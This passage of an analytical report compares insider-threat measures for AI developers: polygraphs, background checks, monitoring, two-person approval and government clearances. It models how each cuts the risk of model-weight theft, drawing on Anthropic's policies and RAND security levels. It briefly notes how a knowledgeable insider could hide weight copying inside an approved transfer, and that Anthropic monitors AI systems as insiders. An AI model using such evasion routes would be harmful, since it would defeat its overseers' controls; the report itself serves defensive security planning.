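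Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The researchers also found that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving US institutions for China and elsewhere, but the pandemic and better opportunities in China may explain part of that increase.

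Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied a related campaign of National Institutes of Health investigations into researchers' foreign ties. US scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. This is stronger evidence than the survey of researchers' fears because it compares what scientists published.

Both campaigns involved criminal charges or the loss of grants, so an employer's screening would probably have milder effects. But AI developers depend heavily on the same group. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the US. A screening programme that drove some of them to a foreign competitor could give that competitor knowledge the company was trying to protect.

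Vetting can also exclude honest applicants. The Associated Press reported in 2017 that about two-thirds of applicants to US Customs and Border Protection failed its polygraph test, more than double the average rate at eight other law enforcement agencies that supplied figures. Customs and Border Protection was struggling to fill its posts at the time. The failure rates do not show how many of the failed applicants were honest, or how many other people never applied.

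### When intrusion is justified

The security argument is strong because nobody can recall a stolen model. A thief can copy the weights without limit and remove the safeguards the developer built in. The harm may also fall on people outside the company who never agreed to the risk, whereas staff with access to the weights have at least chosen the job and can know its conditions in advance.

Suppose the example company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a model worth $1 billion, and that monitoring would halve that chance. Monitoring would then be worth roughly $5 million a year, or $10,000 for each of the 500 people who can reach the weights. Extending it to all 5,000 staff without reducing the risk further would lower the figure to $1,000 per person. Counting damage to the public would raise both amounts.

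The risk of irreversible harm makes preventing theft more valuable, but it supports intrusion only where the intrusion reduces theft. It does not make a polygraph more accurate. It is a stronger reason to log every transfer of model weights, which reveals little about anyone's private life, than to read messages or analyse faces.

Telling staff that they are monitored is the best-supported of the usual privacy safeguards. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. Stress rose regardless of the type of monitoring, so notice seems to reduce resentment but not stress. A company can tell staff what it logs without revealing which patterns trigger an alert.

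The same finding about invasiveness and Thiel's result on fair treatment indirectly support limiting monitoring to a stated purpose. This limit also prevents managers from misusing security logs to check how hard people work or whom they talk to about a union.

Keeping data for only a short time is recommended, and is a legal principle in the EU, but there isn't comparable evidence that it makes staff better off. It limits what a hacker or a curious manager can find, but it can also destroy evidence. Linwei Ding made most of his uploads more than six months before Google began to look closely, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the record of most of them. Keeping transfer logs for longer, and letting analysts search old ones only with approval, would preserve the evidence with less intrusion. US rules also require employers to keep records of any permitted polygraph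 test for three years.

Experts also recommend independent review, and laws partly require it. Reviewers and appeals could correct false accusations, but before claiming that they reduce harm, a company would have to record how often they overturn decisions and whether they were right to do so.

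## Screening regimes compared for one example company

A US developer that cannot lawfully polygraph its staff can still reduce insider risk by checking people more thoroughly, monitoring what they do, or giving fewer of them the chance to cause serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published some information about their own choices.

### Anthropic's policy on insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the ASL-3 security standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic aimed to protect those models' weights from most attackers, including criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams. The policy also listed Anthropic's own employees among the attackers, but a footnote excluded both "sophisticated" insiders and state-compromised ones.

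A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Everyone else is a basic insider. The 500 people at the example company who can reach model weights would all be sophisticated insiders. The company would be promising protection against the other 4,500 staff, who are the least able to steal a model.

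Critics objected that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop the employee may not be able to stop the criminals either. They also said the definition left it unclear whether "insiders" included people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. Anthropic staff replied that theft by a cloud partner was outside the policy's scope, and one of them said the next version should be clearer.

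The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the official reason for the exclusion. Anthropic was worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats its safeguards than through theft. It judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change that risk much. This argument is reasonable for mass misuse, but it doesn't help a company mainly worried about a competitor or a foreign state, since either needs only one copy.

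Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models, because Anthropic found them too rigid. For models that could automate most AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

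Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, gives a target date of 1 January 2027, though the company describes such targets as public goals, not hard commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research centre GovAI, welcomed the roadmap's transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

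The 2025 exclusion limited Anthropic's promises more than its practices. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a form of two-person approval in which nobody has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. In October 2024 Anthropic also planned research tools that would work without direct access to the weights, and fake weights that would expose anyone who opened them. It later listed two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth among its ASL-3 measures. All of these make theft harder for people with legitimate access, though Anthropic has not published figures on how well they work.

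In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed access to its own risk reports. It had promised to share the unredacted versions with all staff who held its regular internal clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth.

### OpenAI and the White House accord

OpenAI is advertising for a *Personnel Security Specialist* to handle clearance requests, briefings and records for employees who support classified government work. Applicants must already be eligible for access to top secret information and be able to pass any polygraph that a government customer requires. The advertisement also mentions background checks for applicants. The polygraph condition applies to the specialist, and the advertisement does not suggest that OpenAI gives polygraphs to the staff who can access its model weights.

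Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying the White House, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that the companies are due to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" could include rules on who may access model weights, but it is not yet clear whether the standards will cover staff vetting, so a company designing a screening programme now cannot rely on them to settle that.

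### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research organisation, published five security levels for model weights in 2024, each defined by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to research ideas, which are harder to protect because they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. The table gives examples of the staff measures the paper added at each level.

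| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added staff measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Screening of new hires, software that analyses behaviour, spot checks |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Two-person access to the most sensitive ideas, travel rules, compulsory holidays |
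| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compulsory holidays are an old precaution in banking. Someone hiding a fraud often has to be present to keep it hidden, so a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice it.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has measured whether companies at level 4 lose fewer secrets than companies at level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in 2025, three of them experts on attacks that use human sources. The specialists agreed that insiders were a primary risk but disagreed about the stricter measures, mainly over whether the benefits justified the damage to productivity and culture.

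In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that an AI developer could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private money. They think level 5 would take at least five years and need government help. A company that wants cleared staff therefore has to start long before it needs them.

### Five regimes and four kinds of insider

The example company could choose among five regimes:

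- identity and background checks for all 5,000 staff
- yearly polygraph tests for all 5,000
- clearance-style vetting of the 500 who can reach model weights, covering their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct
- monitoring of everyone's activity on company systems
- access to weights for only 50 people, with two-person approval each time

Each regime must deal with several kinds of insider. A planted agent works for a foreign service from the start. A recruited or coerced employee joins honestly and later gives in to money, persuasion or threats. A departing opportunist takes files to a new job, and an aggrieved saboteur wants to damage the company's work. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

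| Regime | Planted agent | Recruited or coerced employee | Departing opportunist | Aggrieved saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Some benefit if the identity is false | Little | Little | Little |
| Polygraphs | Uncertain | Uncertain, and only after recruitment | Little | Little |
| Clearance-style vetting | Some | Some, if repeated | Little | Little |
| Activity monitoring | Some | Some | Good for large transfers | Some |
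| Limited access and approval | Good for weights | Good for weights | Good for weights | Good only if it covers code changes |

Background checks work best against a planted agent with an invented past. A foreign service could instead recruit a real student with a genuine degree and no criminal record, who would pass. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that such people are hard to detect. Their main defence at level 4 is to divide research into compartments so that one agent cannot collect all of it. At level 5 they add cleared staff, which they call a more direct but still imperfect defence.

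Two-person approval is especially useful to a coerced employee. If a foreign government threatens an employee's family, the employee can truthfully say that they can't access the weights without a colleague's approval. A government that knows about the rule may also have less reason to make the threat.

A departing opportunist may form a plan only after accepting another job, so any earlier test would probably find little. Limiting access to weights does not stop a saboteur who edits training code. Requiring a second person to approve each edit can help, but the reviewer may miss one bad line in a long change.

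The regimes also differ in how many hours of work they require. The next table uses these assumptions: 1,000 new hires a year, four hours per background check, two hours per polygraph session, and 20 hours per clearance-style investigation. As before, we assume that clearing an innocent person who fails a polygraph takes 40 hours and closing a false monitoring alert takes half an hour.

| Regime | False positives in a year | Staff hours in the first year | Legality for a private US developer | Evidence |
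|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Unmeasured, mostly wrong or misread records | 4,000 | Lawful with limits | Fair for false identities, weak for future theft |
| Polygraphs | About 799 people | 42,000 | Illegal | Weak for screening |
| Clearance-style vetting | Unmeasured, 50 people if the rate is 10 percent | 10,000, plus time to resolve concerns | Partly lawful, with a risk of discrimination | Weak, no published estimate of harm prevented |
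| Activity monitoring | About 1,250 alerts | 625 | Generally lawful, subject to privacy law | Mostly simulated offenders |
| Limited access and approval | No one is accused | 1,250, plus lost research time | Generally lawful | Expert judgement, no trials |

The 1,250 hours in the last row assume that each of the 50 people requests access twice a week and each request takes 15 minutes of a colleague's time. The 450 people who lose access may lose more time in total. If each loses an hour a week to slower tools and waiting, the company loses about 22,500 hours a year, or the work of around 13 full-time staff. Research tools that let people run experiments without direct access to the weights, like those Anthropic planned, could prevent most of that loss. A company should build and test such tools before cutting the list.

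Security is expensive under any of these regimes. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. At the example company, that would be 250 to 500 people.

### Cutting access from 500 people to 50

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a malicious insider. If a company gives 500 people access to its model weights, that group contains 0.5 malicious insiders on average, or one for every two such companies. If the company reduces the group to 50 people, the average falls to 0.05.

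The company could instead leave the group at 500 and screen everyone in it with the test assumed throughout, which has 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false-positive rate. The test would miss a fifth of the insiders, leaving an average of 0.1 insiders with access. It would also flag about 80 innocent people.

That result is the best that screening could achieve, because it requires the company to remove access from everyone who fails, including the 80 innocent people. The company could instead investigate each person who fails and restore their access unless it finds proof. If investigators can prove the case against only half of the malicious insiders they examine, an average of 0.3 malicious insiders keep their access.

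Cutting access looks better on both counts, and it does not require the company to work out who is dishonest. But the figure of 0.05 depends on several assumptions:

- The 50 people who keep access are no more likely to be malicious than the 450 who lose it.
- The 450 cannot reach the weights another way, for example through a shared account or an administrator's permissions.
- Losing access does not turn anyone against the company.
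- Recruiters do not change their targets.

The last assumption is the weakest. A foreign service that wants the weights will try to find out who can still reach them and approach those people. Let t be the share of malicious insiders who would "follow the access" in this way, because a recruiter who would have approached one of the 500 now approaches one of the 50. The average number of malicious insiders with access is then:

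0.5 × [0.1 × (1 − t) + t] = 0.05 + 0.45t

If no insiders follow the access, cutting the list leaves an average of 0.05 insiders with access. If half follow it, the average is 0.275, and if all do, it stays at 0.5 and the company gains nothing by cutting the list. Screening with the best result would leave fewer insiders with access than cutting the list if more than about 11 percent of insiders followed the access (t = 1/9). With the more realistic screening result of 0.3, that threshold is about 56 percent.

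Nobody knows the value of t. It is probably high for foreign services and low for opportunists and people with grievances, who act on whatever access they already have. Even a determined recruiter would have more trouble recruiting from a group of 50 than from 500, since fewer of them will be in debt or open to flattery, and each failed approach risks a report to the company. The company can also protect 50 people much better, for example by briefing each of them on how recruiters operate.

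### What a second person adds

Two-person approval helps even if a malicious insider is among the 50, because that person needs either a second insider or a colleague who doesn't notice anything wrong. If insiders are independent of one another, the chance of having at least two is about 9 percent in a group of 500 and about 0.1 percent in a group of 50. A recruiter who already has one source might look for another, so the real chance is higher, but the two would have to cooperate without being discovered.

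An inattentive colleague is the more likely weakness. Under the assumptions above, the 50 people would make 5,000 requests a year, nearly all of them honest, so approvers may get used to saying yes. A thief can also make a request that looks exactly like ordinary work, which even a careful approver has no reason to refuse.

The company can make approval more useful by granting only the permissions a task needs. A researcher who asks to test a model could then run it but not copy it. The company can also test its approvers with simulated improper requests, just as it can test its monitoring with simulated thefts.

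Approval also has to cover the people who run the approval system, because an administrator who can add accounts or switch off the rule can act without a colleague's consent. Anthropic's recommendation to extend controls to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff addresses the same problem.

### A combined regime under different assumptions

The example company could combine the lawful measures. It would check everyone's identity and background, limit weight access to 50 people, require two-person approval, and send an alert whenever weights leave its network. It would question people only when it had a specific reason.

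The table estimates how many malicious insiders would succeed in stealing the weights. It assumes that every insider with access tries once, and that alerts stop the stated share of the attempts that get past approval. It also assumes that background checks have no effect, because nobody has measured how many malicious insiders they keep out.

| Assumptions | Insiders who follow the access | Attempts stopped by approval | Remaining attempts stopped by alerts | Average number who succeed |
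|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people with access, no other controls | Not applicable | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Favourable | None | 50% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Middle | Half | 50% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Colleagues approve everything | Half | 0% | 50% | 0.14 |
| Recruiters adapt fully | All | 50% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic | All | 20% | 20% | 0.32 |

The combined regime reduces theft in every row, preventing 86 percent of thefts in the middle case and 36 percent in the pessimistic case. Screening the 500 would prevent slightly more than 36 percent even if investigators proved only half of the true flags, but it would also put about 80 innocent people under suspicion.

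Approval and alerts may also fail together. An insider who knows how both work could hide the copying inside an approved transfer to a customer's servers. If approval stopped half of all attempts and alerts stopped none of the rest, the middle case would rise from 0.07 to 0.14.

Adding a polygraph test for the 50 people would lower the middle case from 0.07 to 0.01 at best. It would flag about 8 innocent people, or roughly 145 for each additional theft prevented. The test would also be illegal for a private US developer.

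These estimates cover only the theft of weights. Limiting access to weights would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied documents, but dividing research into compartments could reduce that kind of loss. Limiting a research plan to the 100 people working on the project, instead of opening it to all 5,000 staff, would cut the average number of malicious insiders who can read it from 5 to 0.1.

Compartments hinder research more when they apply to ideas than when they apply to weights, because researchers often make progress by combining results from different projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. The example company could similarly place strict limits on its weights and a few of its most valuable methods, and use ordinary need-to-know rules for the rest.

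### Government clearances for AI staff

Some security specialists want governments to help vet the staff of AI developers. Gekker and colleagues argue that an ordinary commercial check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs, so it cannot reveal contact with a foreign intelligence service or debts that make someone vulnerable to blackmail. Government investigators can examine a person's finances, foreign travel and associates, and in some cases lying to them has legal consequences.

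Even if clearance vetting catches no one, a developer with cleared staff can also receive classified warnings about the groups trying to steal its models and bid for classified contracts. The company could learn from such a warning which employees a foreign service is approaching, and would learn more from it than from any test of those employees.

Gekker and colleagues describe two versions of enhanced background checks. A government could extend its normal clearance process to researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could investigate something narrower, such as links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, but the conflicts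 of interest they disclose relate more to other recommendations, such as audits and simulated attacks, than to clearances.

Of the proposal's two main examples, the North Korean workers support it better. They were already using stolen identities when they applied, so better vetting could have exposed them. Ding is a weaker example because a clearance investigation would probably have found nothing when Google hired him. Repeated checks might have found his Beijing start-up, but only if he declared it or investigators could search Chinese records.

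Security clearance vetting has also failed to stop serious spies, including Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, though nobody can count the agents it has discouraged from applying.

The effect on hiring may be a greater problem. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the country come from abroad. A strict rule could force a developer to take some of its best people off its most important models. The narrower investigation would avoid a formal citizenship rule, but investigators who focus on foreign contacts would still find more to question in immigrants' lives. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research, make a company less attractive to talented people and leave it too dependent on a few individuals.

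A clearance requirement also gives the government influence over who works on a private company's models. An official could delay or withdraw the clearance of a researcher who has criticised government policy, and the company might have no way to challenge the decision. Any law extending clearances to AI developers would need published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the agency that made the decision.

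Limiting access first would reduce all of these problems, because the government would have to vet 50 people instead of 500. If vetting kept out a third of the malicious insiders among those 50, the average number of successful thieves in the middle case would fall from 0.07 to 0.05. The company could get the same reduction without vetting if its alerts on outgoing weights stopped two-thirds of the remaining attempts instead of half.
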